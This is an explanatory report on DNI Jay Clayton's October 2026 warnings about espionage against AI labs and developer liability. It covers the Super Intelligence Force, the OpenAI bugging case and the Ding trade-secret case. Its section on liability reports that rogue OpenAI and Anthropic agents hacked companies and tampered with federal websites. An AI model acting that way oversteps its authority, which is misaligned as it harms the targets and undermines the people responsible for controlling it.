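# Jay Clayton's October 2026 warnings on AI espionage and the accountability of AI developers

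## Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton is the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president. Since October 2026 he has also chaired the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on artificial intelligence. In interviews with CNBC and Fox News in the middle of that month, he warned that government and companies must guard against foreign espionage and said that AI developers must answer for the harm their products do, including break-ins by AI agents acting on their own.

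### Some terms

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. Its model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, are among its most valuable secrets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can open a page, run a program or log in to a server itself. It often does so without anyone approving each step, so it can break into a computer system without being told to.

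Researchers mostly use "super intelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses humans. Officials in the Trump administration use it, or "SI" for short, for AI of every kind, because the president told them to. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). When the Force refers to an "SI company", it therefore means an AI company. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order for now applies the existing definition of AI in Title 15 of the US Code to the new term, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose an updated one to Congress. The Title 15 definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals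 that people set, which is broad enough to include a film-recommendation service.

### From Wall Street to the intelligence post

Clayton came to intelligence from corporate law. According to his answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees*, he took degrees in engineering, economics and law, and clerked for a federal judge in Philadelphia. He worked at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell from October 1995 to April 2017, including about five years in its London office. From May 2017 to December 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets and the companies that sell shares on them.

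Clayton then spent four years in finance, chiefly as chairman of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. He also sat on the board of American Express and advised the cryptocurrency companies Fireblocks and Electric Capital. He was a CNBC contributor from 2021 to 2024, and one of his October interviews was on that channel. In April 2025 he became US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

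Clayton's employment record lists no post at an intelligence agency. In his questionnaire answer about national security expertise, he first cited his work at the prosecutor's office, where he oversaw a unit that deals daily with intelligence and counterterrorism personnel and that prosecuted the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. He wrote that he had learned more about counterespionage, among other subjects, in that job. He also wrote that he had engaged in national security matters "episodically" during his SEC years.

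He took a steadier interest in China. At the SEC he helped prepare a presidential working group's July 2020 report on the risks Chinese companies pose to American investors. He and his staff then worked with senators on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, a law that can force foreign companies off American exchanges if American regulators cannot inspect their audits. In September 2023, while in the private sector, he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party about the threat to US financial stability. This work concerned money and disclosure rather than computer security, but he had spent years treating business with China as a security question before AI became part of his work.

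Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May 2026. Trump made Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, acting director. Pulte had no intelligence experience, and nearly all Senate Democrats responded to his appointment by voting against taking up the renewal of a major surveillance law, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). In June Trump nominated Clayton, then called off his confirmation hearing on the morning he was to appear. Trump said he would reschedule it only if the Senate confirmed Clayton's successor as prosecutor. The hearing took place on 15 July.

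Clayton told the senators that AI was "a game changer", both an opportunity and a threat, and that "you better get your arms around it". *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026), a report on the hearing by the Indian news agency IANS, focuses mostly on economics. "National security and economic security are synonymous," Clayton said. He said adversaries look for economic as well as military ways to harm Americans, and that intelligence assessments should deal more with the economic effects of events.

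Clayton cited export controls on advanced computer chips as an example of how commerce and security overlap. He recalled cases of people trying to divert restricted chips to China, and said the intelligence agencies should work closely with the departments responsible for commerce and technology. He counted China among America's main strategic adversaries, along with Russia and Iran.

IANS did not report Clayton saying anything about holding AI developers accountable for their products, though he may have mentioned it in remarks the story left out. His October warning about espionage clearly continues what he said in July, while the demand for accountability looks like a newer theme that came with his chairmanship of the Force.

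Clayton lost the Democrats' votes over other matters. As a prosecutor, he had subpoenaed *New York Times* journalists over their reporting on security concerns about the president's new aircraft, a gift from Qatar. At the hearing, he said that officials had certified Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election but declined to say that Biden had won it. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, had worked with Clayton when Clayton was at the SEC and said he liked him, but said he was "bitterly disappointed", according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favour.

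### What a DNI can and cannot do

Congress created the office in 2004, after inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. The DNI heads the US intelligence community, which now has 18 members. He sets priorities for what they collect and analyse, draws up their joint budget, and makes rules for sharing information among them. He is also the president's main adviser on intelligence.

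He does not run their operations. The CIA has its own director, and half of the 18 agencies belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The FBI, which hunts foreign spies inside the United States, answers to the attorney general. The DNI's office was also shrinking when Clayton arrived. Roll Call reported that on the day of the Senate vote, Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals and put the staff cut at about 30 per cent within weeks.

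A DNI has hardly any power over private companies. He cannot arrest anyone, bring charges or impose fines, and the law that created his office does not let him inspect a frontier lab or order it to change a product. The closest he has to such a power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the DNI and the attorney general jointly direct communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Section 702 covers intelligence gathering, not the safety of AI products, and it had lapsed by the time the Senate confirmed Clayton.

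That leaves a DNI with information and advice. He can make sure a lab learns when a foreign service is after its secrets, and he can tell the president what he thinks should happen. He is well placed to warn about espionage, since the agencies he coordinates watch foreign services.

Clayton's current post is a weaker position from which to warn about accountability, and it gives him less enforcement power than his earlier posts did. As chair of the SEC, he led an agency that could sue companies and seek penalties, and as US attorney he could bring criminal charges. He says AI developers must answer for harm, but any policing of them now falls to others. The Justice Department prosecutes espionage, the theft of trade secrets and computer break-ins. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can investigate companies and take them to court.

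### The Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on Sunday 4 October. He wrote that it would build on a voluntary accord on AI risks that he and the heads of AI companies had made five days earlier, after a White House summit with technology executives. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported both the accord and the renaming order, which Trump signed the same day. He gave the Force the job of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology while protecting Americans' interests. It also handles the government's dealings with AI developers, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

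Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Open Magazine reported that they answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

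Reports on the day differed slightly about who was in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders of the Force, while *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) named Clayton as the leader. The roles were clearer by mid-month, when *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described Clayton as the chair and Michael as a vice chair.

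The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the defense secretary and David Sacks, who formerly coordinated White House AI policy and was informally known as the "AI czar". Ruberry's list, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from the Justice Department. Of the four leaders, only Ferguson runs an agency that can sue an AI company over how it treats consumers.

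The chairmanship also does not give Clayton the enforcement powers that his own office lacks. A president can set up a task force with an announcement, but the power to penalise a company must come from a law passed by Congress. The Force can coordinate, ask questions and recommend. Stronger action depends on the existing legal powers of a member's agency, or on persuading Trump to act.

Clayton now speaks for the government on a wider range of subjects. He leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

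Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October. The charter started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from the day of the meeting. Clayton was on CNBC the morning after the meeting.

### Timeline, 29 September to 18 October 2026

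- **29 September:** Trump meets technology executives at the White House. He signs the order renaming AI "super intelligence", and he and AI company chiefs sign the accord.
- **4 October:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force and names its four leaders.
- **15 October:** The Force meets officially for the first time and adopts its charter.
- **16 October:** Clayton appears on CNBC's morning programme *Squawk Box*.
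- **By 18 October:** Clayton has also spoken to Fox News, and the authorities have made an arrest over a recording device found at OpenAI.

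## What Clayton said on CNBC and Fox News

On CNBC, Clayton discussed espionage, weak points in infrastructure and the Force's plans. On Fox News, he discussed companies whose AI products hack websites. Some of his remarks were claims of fact, others described government policy, and a few were threats of enforcement, which would require legal authority to carry out.

### Espionage and infrastructure on CNBC

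According to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026), Clayton said on *Squawk Box* on Friday 16 October that both commercial espionage (stealing secrets for a business) and state-sponsored espionage were "realities", and that business and government should stay on their guard. Hardly anyone would dispute that both happen, but calling them "realities" does not establish how often spies target AI companies or how much they get.

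Clayton went further when he discussed the recording device that prosecutors say a former employee planted in an OpenAI conference room. He said the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with American leadership in AI. The charge does not include that motive. EconoTimes noted that the case concerns an alleged interception of conversations and that prosecutors have not charged the man with espionage. People also bug rooms for money or out of a personal grudge. Clayton may have seen intelligence that prosecutors have not made public, but unless it is released, his remark is an informed official's interpretation and does not show that a competitor or a foreign state was behind the bugging.

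He also said that AI amplifies existing risks in the country's digital infrastructure, including systems that support public services, national defence and global communications. For example, hackers could already break into a water company that runs outdated software without using AI, but AI might help them find the flaw faster or attack many such companies at once. If Clayton is right, repairing old systems would help, as would putting safeguards on AI models.

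This warning is about people who use AI to attack. Those people are the culprits, and the AI developer is more like a toolmaker whose customer commits a crime. When an agent breaks in without instructions, there may be no human culprit, and attention shifts to the company that built or ran it.

### The subcommittees and the FTC

Clayton told CNBC that the Force had set up three subcommittees at its first meeting the day before. One will coordinate with private companies on critical infrastructure, another will handle reporting and response, and the third will deal with law enforcement and responsibility.

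This was a preliminary statement of policy. It showed how the Force had divided its work, but forming a subcommittee places no duty on companies. The last subcommittee's remit comes closest to Clayton's demand that developers answer for harm. None of the three remits mentions protecting AI companies' own secrets, although work on law enforcement could include prosecuting people who steal them. Espionage was more prominent in the interview than in the Force's published division of labour.

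The accord behind the Force's work adds no legal pressure either. EconoTimes reported that Trump has described the companies' pledges as morally binding. A company that breaks a moral commitment may lose trust or political favour, but a court needs a legal basis to punish it.

Clayton's strongest statement on CNBC was about the FTC. When asked whether the agency would enforce the law vigorously and could prevent the release of models, he answered "yes, absolutely". Clayton is well placed to know what the FTC intends, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Force. But Clayton does not run the agency and cannot commit it to a case. Its power to stop a release depends on its statutes and the courts. Clayton was signalling that companies should expect enforcement, but he did not announce a plan to block any particular model.

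Clayton's "Yes" about AI agents harming people followed two questions asked together, so he may have been agreeing with both or with only one. Presenting it in a headline as a direct answer to either question goes beyond what he clearly said.

Clayton had discussed AI regulation on CNBC at least ten months before the October interviews, and before he had any role in setting AI policy. Squawk Pod's *AI Commission in the House, Reaction to Chip Sales in the GOP* (2025), a *Squawk Box* podcast episode dated 10 December 2025, features him as US attorney in Manhattan. The episode notes list AI regulation among his subjects, along with affordability and crime in New York. They do not give his position, so they leave unclear whether he has since become more or less willing to act against AI companies.

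### The "cop on the beat" on Fox News

Clayton's other interview was on *My View with Lara Trump*, probably on Saturday 17 October. The programme usually airs on Saturday evenings, and Fox published its article about the interview on Sunday 18 October.

Lara Trump is the president's daughter-in-law. Media Matters, a liberal group that has long criticised Fox, has called it "wildly unethical" for the network to give her a programme on which she promotes the president's agenda and often interviews his senior officials. Viewers had less reason to expect hard questions from her than from a host with no stake in the administration. The obvious hard question for Clayton was which law makes an AI company liable.

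According to Fox's headline for *Trump intel chief warns AI firms on hacks* (Bacall, 2026), Clayton said that a "new department" was the "cop on the beat". Only "cop on the beat" is in quotation marks in the headline, so "new department" may be Fox's wording. The term is wrong if it refers to the Force, because Congress creates federal departments by law and gives them budgets and powers, whereas the Force has no legal powers of its own. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) correctly described the new body as a government task force.

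The police comparison has the same weakness. The Force cannot stop suspects or make arrests as a police officer can, though it can alert the FTC or the Justice Department to a case. American officials have long used "cop on the beat" for regulators such as the FTC and the SEC, which Clayton once led. He may have meant that the Force would make sure such agencies did their jobs. The remark makes sense as a threat of enforcement only if one of those agencies acts.

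### Who is "responsible" for a hack

Clayton's other main point in the Fox interview was that AI companies are responsible when their products hack websites. This is Bacall's summary rather than a direct quotation, so the exact wording should not be attributed to Clayton. The wording matters because a "product" could hack a website on a criminal's orders or without anyone's orders. Fox's page title for the article refers to "rogue agents", which narrows the warning to agents acting on their own.

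AI agents were already a political problem for the administration. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* reported that agents from the two companies had hacked other companies. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that OpenAI agents had also tampered with websites of three federal agencies, including the SEC, Clayton's old agency. On 29 September, a reporter asked Trump who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking (transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon*, 2026). According to Fox, Clayton thinks the company should be held accountable.

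As a statement of policy, this fits other reporting on the administration. Eight days before Fox published its article, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. The day after the Fox article, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the Force as focusing on current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

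Fox's summary also said that the White House was moving to establish "guardrails" for AI. Readers might take that to mean safety requirements that a company must meet before it releases a model. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed. A court decides who must pay, and the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to take more care.

Clayton's claim is much less secure as a statement of existing law. Stanciuc reported that experts doubted whether American law covers rogue agents, and that Congress was drafting bills. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise found that existing laws and regulations might not give a clear answer. The most defensible reading of Clayton's claim is that the administration intends to hold developers responsible, but a court might not agree.

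## The recording device found at OpenAI

CNBC asked Clayton about espionage because Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, had been arrested a week earlier. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.

Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* that Alfozan had worked at Meta. OpenAI hired him in July 2025. He was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's court reporting. The firm also lists a Saudi prince as a partner, but CNBC reported no accusation against the prince.

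### From the searches to the arrest

The allegations come from a criminal complaint, a sworn statement in which an investigator sets out enough evidence to justify an arrest. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds details that BBC News took from it.

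The complaint alleges that from 17 August to 16 September, Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, including where "leadership and exec" meetings took place, where outside partners usually met the company, and which meetings a particular room had that day. A month of questions about where executives meet is harder to explain innocently than an engineer looking up a room.

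Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, install, test, disguise and remotely access a recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes prompts about live listening, recording triggered by speech, and encrypting the memory card so that only someone with the key could play the recordings. Prosecutors attribute the prompts to Alfozan because the account shared several identifiers with his.

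On 27 and 28 September, the same account allegedly submitted prompts about the device that OpenAI later found, including its MAC address, which identifies a piece of network hardware. Hardly anyone could have known that address before OpenAI's staff found the device. If proven at trial, the match would tie the account to this particular recorder, which general questions about building one would not do. Prosecutors would still have to show who wrote the prompts.

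OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device around 28 September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, it was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. Staff found it around 30 September, and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there.

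On 5 October, five days after the discovery, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder similar to the first. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says that the 5 October footage shows him planting a device. This conflicts with the complaint, according to which staff had found the recorder before he looked behind the television. The footage is better evidence that he knew where the recorder had been than that he planted it.

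The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The court unsealed the complaint on 13 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Clayton was already treating the case as a foreign threat three days before he went on CNBC. In a statement in the Justice Department's release, he said the case showed why winning the global race in super intelligence mattered to national security, and he promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats". The release does not accuse any government of involvement.

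### The charge and the alternatives

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. A conviction could bring up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000 and three years of supervised release. The law protects conversations whose speakers can reasonably expect privacy. A jury would not have to decide whether the executives discussed anything valuable or who was going to hear the recording. Because the offence includes attempts, prosecutors could in principle win a conviction even if the recorder captured nothing usable.

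Prosecutors have stressed that Alfozan did not attend many of the meetings he allegedly recorded, probably because federal law usually lets people record conversations they take part in.

Espionage and trade-secret charges would require prosecutors to prove more. They would have to show that Alfozan took or tried to take a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. They would also have to prove something about whom he meant to benefit. The table compares his charge with three others, all from Title 18 of the US Code, the main body of federal criminal law.

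| Offence | What prosecutors must prove, in brief | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of oral communications (section 2511) | The defendant intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to record a private conversation | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | The defendant took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
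| Economic espionage (section 1831) | The defendant took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years |
| Acting as a foreign government's agent (section 951) | The defendant acted in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |

An engineer who sold a secret to a private competitor could be guilty of theft of trade secrets without committing economic espionage. The foreign-agent offence does not require a secret. Federal prosecutors in the same district used it in an earlier case with several defendants, *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

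Prosecutors had not charged any of the three more serious offences when Clayton spoke on 16 October, and press reports up to 3 December mention only the interception count. They could still add the others. Prosecutors often start with a charge they can prove quickly, especially when they think a suspect is about to leave the country, and add more later.

### The fight over bail

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character". He said the defence would investigate what had happened, who was responsible and why, and asked the public to withhold judgment.

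Prosecutors argued that Alfozan would flee if the court released him. He had booked one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their three-month-old son from San Francisco to Riyadh, via Istanbul, on 12 October. He was arrested three days before the flight, and his wife and son then left without him. According to prosecutors, the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for them, and after the airline cancelled that flight, a Saudi military officer booked them business-class seats to Qatar.

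The defence had an answer to each point. *OpenAI bugging case comes to court* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported its claim that 96 of the 138 airline bookings in Alfozan's email since January 2021 were one-way, because he liked to keep his schedule flexible. The defence also said he had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and come back. 凤凰网 reported its explanation that the officer was his wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and meant to return. If the booking figures are right, the one-way ticket proves little. The paternity leave should be easy to check, since OpenAI would normally have a record of any request.

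The Saudi government's offer to pay Alfozan's bail did more to hurt his chances of release. At a hearing on 19 October, the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, asked about a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles that offered to cover all of it. Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque. Bail works because the defendant, or someone close to him, loses money if he flees. If a government can pay any sum, bail gives him little reason to stay. Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail.

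Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 17 November Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027, after the defence asked for a speedy trial. Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. The two sides were also arguing over whether the defence could use Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to review the evidence.

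Tse changed his mind about bail on 24 November, saying that a case limited to intercepting conversations did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), which carries an AFP report. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. He set a $1 million bond, half to be put up by Alfozan and the rest guaranteed by three long-standing friends. This met Tse's October objection, because the friends would now lose money if Alfozan fled. Alfozan must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

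In the motion that led to that ruling, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the engineer's release, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him as much reason to flee as before. His lawyer said he was complying with every condition of it, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing for the afternoon of 3 December, and KQED and Focal News published their reports before it.

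### Who the recordings were for

Clayton had linked the case to a race to match or overtake American AI. That link is correct only if the recordings were useful to a competitor and Alfozan intended them for one outside the United States.

There is good evidence that recordings from the room would be useful to a competitor. The complaint says that meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans, strategic decisions and dealings with governments. A competitor who learned which lines of research had worked for OpenAI could skip many failed experiments, though overheard talk would not give it a working model.

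Prosecutors have since disclosed much more than Clayton could cite publicly on 16 October. They say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. The recorder behind the television was not installed until about 28 September, so the earlier recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation. Focal News reported that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that investigators found AI-generated transcripts Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The sorting suggests he planned to use the recordings.

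Prosecutors still say only that many of the discussions involve what "may be" trade secrets. To charge anyone with theft, they would have to identify specific secrets and show that OpenAI had protected them.

The evidence that Alfozan meant the recordings for a foreign competitor is weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, prosecutors say he was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The royal was allegedly recruiting him for an upcoming AI project in Saudi Arabia, and wrote in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Focal News reported that he was also in touch with the Saudi communications and technology ministry.

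These contacts suggest a possible motive, since someone about to join a Saudi AI project might want to bring inside knowledge of OpenAI. But a foreign employer recruiting an engineer would send much the same messages, and the May exchange, which came three months before the first alleged search for executives' rooms, contains no request for information. The consulate's offer of bail is also inconclusive, because governments also help citizens who are not their agents.

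In the filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors said Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also warned of possible "additional serious charges". Alfozan's venture capital work gives some support to the business motive, because an investor who knew OpenAI's product plans could avoid start-ups that OpenAI was about to compete with. If that was his aim, the case has little to do with rivalry between countries.

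Clayton's reading is therefore plausible but unproven. Theft of trade secrets looks the most likely of the more serious charges to follow, because the recordings on Alfozan's computer may supply much of the evidence. A charge of economic espionage would also require a link between the recordings and a foreign government. In the filings journalists have reported, prosecutors do not say that he sent a recording to anyone, took money for one or acted on instructions.

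The January trial may not fill that gap. Unless prosecutors add charges, they can win without proving who was supposed to receive the recordings.

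## How rivals and foreign states obtain AI companies' secrets

On CNBC, Clayton warned about business competitors and foreign states. They often want the same material and obtain it in the same ways, so it is hard to prove which one a thief was working for.

### What is worth stealing

Model weights are the most valuable secret to steal. A thief who has them avoids the cost of training a model and can retrain the copy to drop its refusals. But a thief cannot learn from the weights how to build the next model, and newer models soon overtake the stolen one. Weights are also hard to move out of a company unnoticed because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

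Training methods take up far less space. A researcher can remember which of many expensive experiments worked and take that knowledge, possibly without the owner ever finding out. It may stay useful through several generations of models.

Chip designs can save a competitor years of engineering. Google intended some of the blueprints in the Linwei Ding case, described below, to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A stolen design is little use without a factory that can make the chip, so some buyers seek finished chips instead. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Such smuggling breaks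 export rules but doesn't necessarily expose any secrets.

Business plans go out of date fastest. A competitor could use them to time a product launch or undercut a price. A foreign intelligence service might care more about what a lab has promised the US government.

### Employees

Employees are hard to guard against because they already have access. Outsiders may recruit them by offering money, a senior job or funding for a start-up, or by pressuring their relatives abroad. Other employees act on their own because they want the material for their own business.

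Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

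A San Francisco jury took three hours in January 2026 to convict former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone who did, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

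Prosecutors had cited Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, in which he wrote that he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. Chhabria did not think the evidence as a whole proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would. Chhabria is also the judge in Alfozan's case, so prosecutors who wanted to add an economic espionage charge there would probably need to show more than a defendant's enthusiasm for his country's AI plans.

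Law360's account of the ruling, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, describes the theft as “ad hoc, disorganized and feeble”. The thief still kept Google's secrets in a private account for months.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each remaining count carried up to ten years. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). These penalties might not deter an engineer who hopes to build a company on stolen designs.

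The government also imposed penalties outside the courtroom. On 19 October, the Monday after Clayton's CNBC interview, the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities: Ding's company, an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with that firm. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law against foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require proof that a foreign government was involved, the point on which the espionage charges had failed. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

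Labs try to stop insiders from taking secrets by checking people before hiring them, limiting which files each person can open and watching for unusual copying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it does all three. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on its board.

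Vetting can uncover a false employment history or an undisclosed business, but not an employee's later decision to steal. Ding began copying three years after Google hired him. Monitoring should work better against that kind of theft, and Google did eventually detect it, but the copying had gone on for 11 months. Monitoring is less effective against people who need the secret material for their work, because their normal activity looks much like theft, and it cannot detect what a researcher remembers. Experienced security staff are no guarantee either, since OpenAI had hired Mahairas a year before Alfozan allegedly bugged its conference room.

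### Applicants under false identities

A spy can also get a job at the company under an invented name or someone else's. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that “individuals seeking employment under false identities” had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. In the same filing, it also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees once they are hired, Constantin reported.

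Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits. The warning about pressure on staff may be only this kind of precaution. But Anthropic said that false applicants had already applied, which makes that statement stronger evidence. In the passage Constantin quotes, the company does not say how many there were, name a country or say that any were hired.

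North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs with stolen American identities. Her operation reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. It mainly earned wages for a government under sanctions, but the same access can be used for theft. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some North Korean remote workers had copied their employers' code and demanded money not to release it.

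Employers can meet candidates in person, independently check their documents and past employers, and give new staff little access at first. These measures work against an impostor but do much less against a qualified engineer who applies under his own name while secretly working for someone else. Contractors and suppliers are also a risk, because another company hires their staff and may check them less carefully.

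### Network intrusion

Hackers get into a company's network through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee they have tricked, then look for files worth copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that US officials attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers used AI for much of the work and targeted more than 20 organisations.

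They copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days taking the system apart. From this one intrusion they learned how the product was designed, what parts it used, which suppliers it depended on and what the company planned to announce next.

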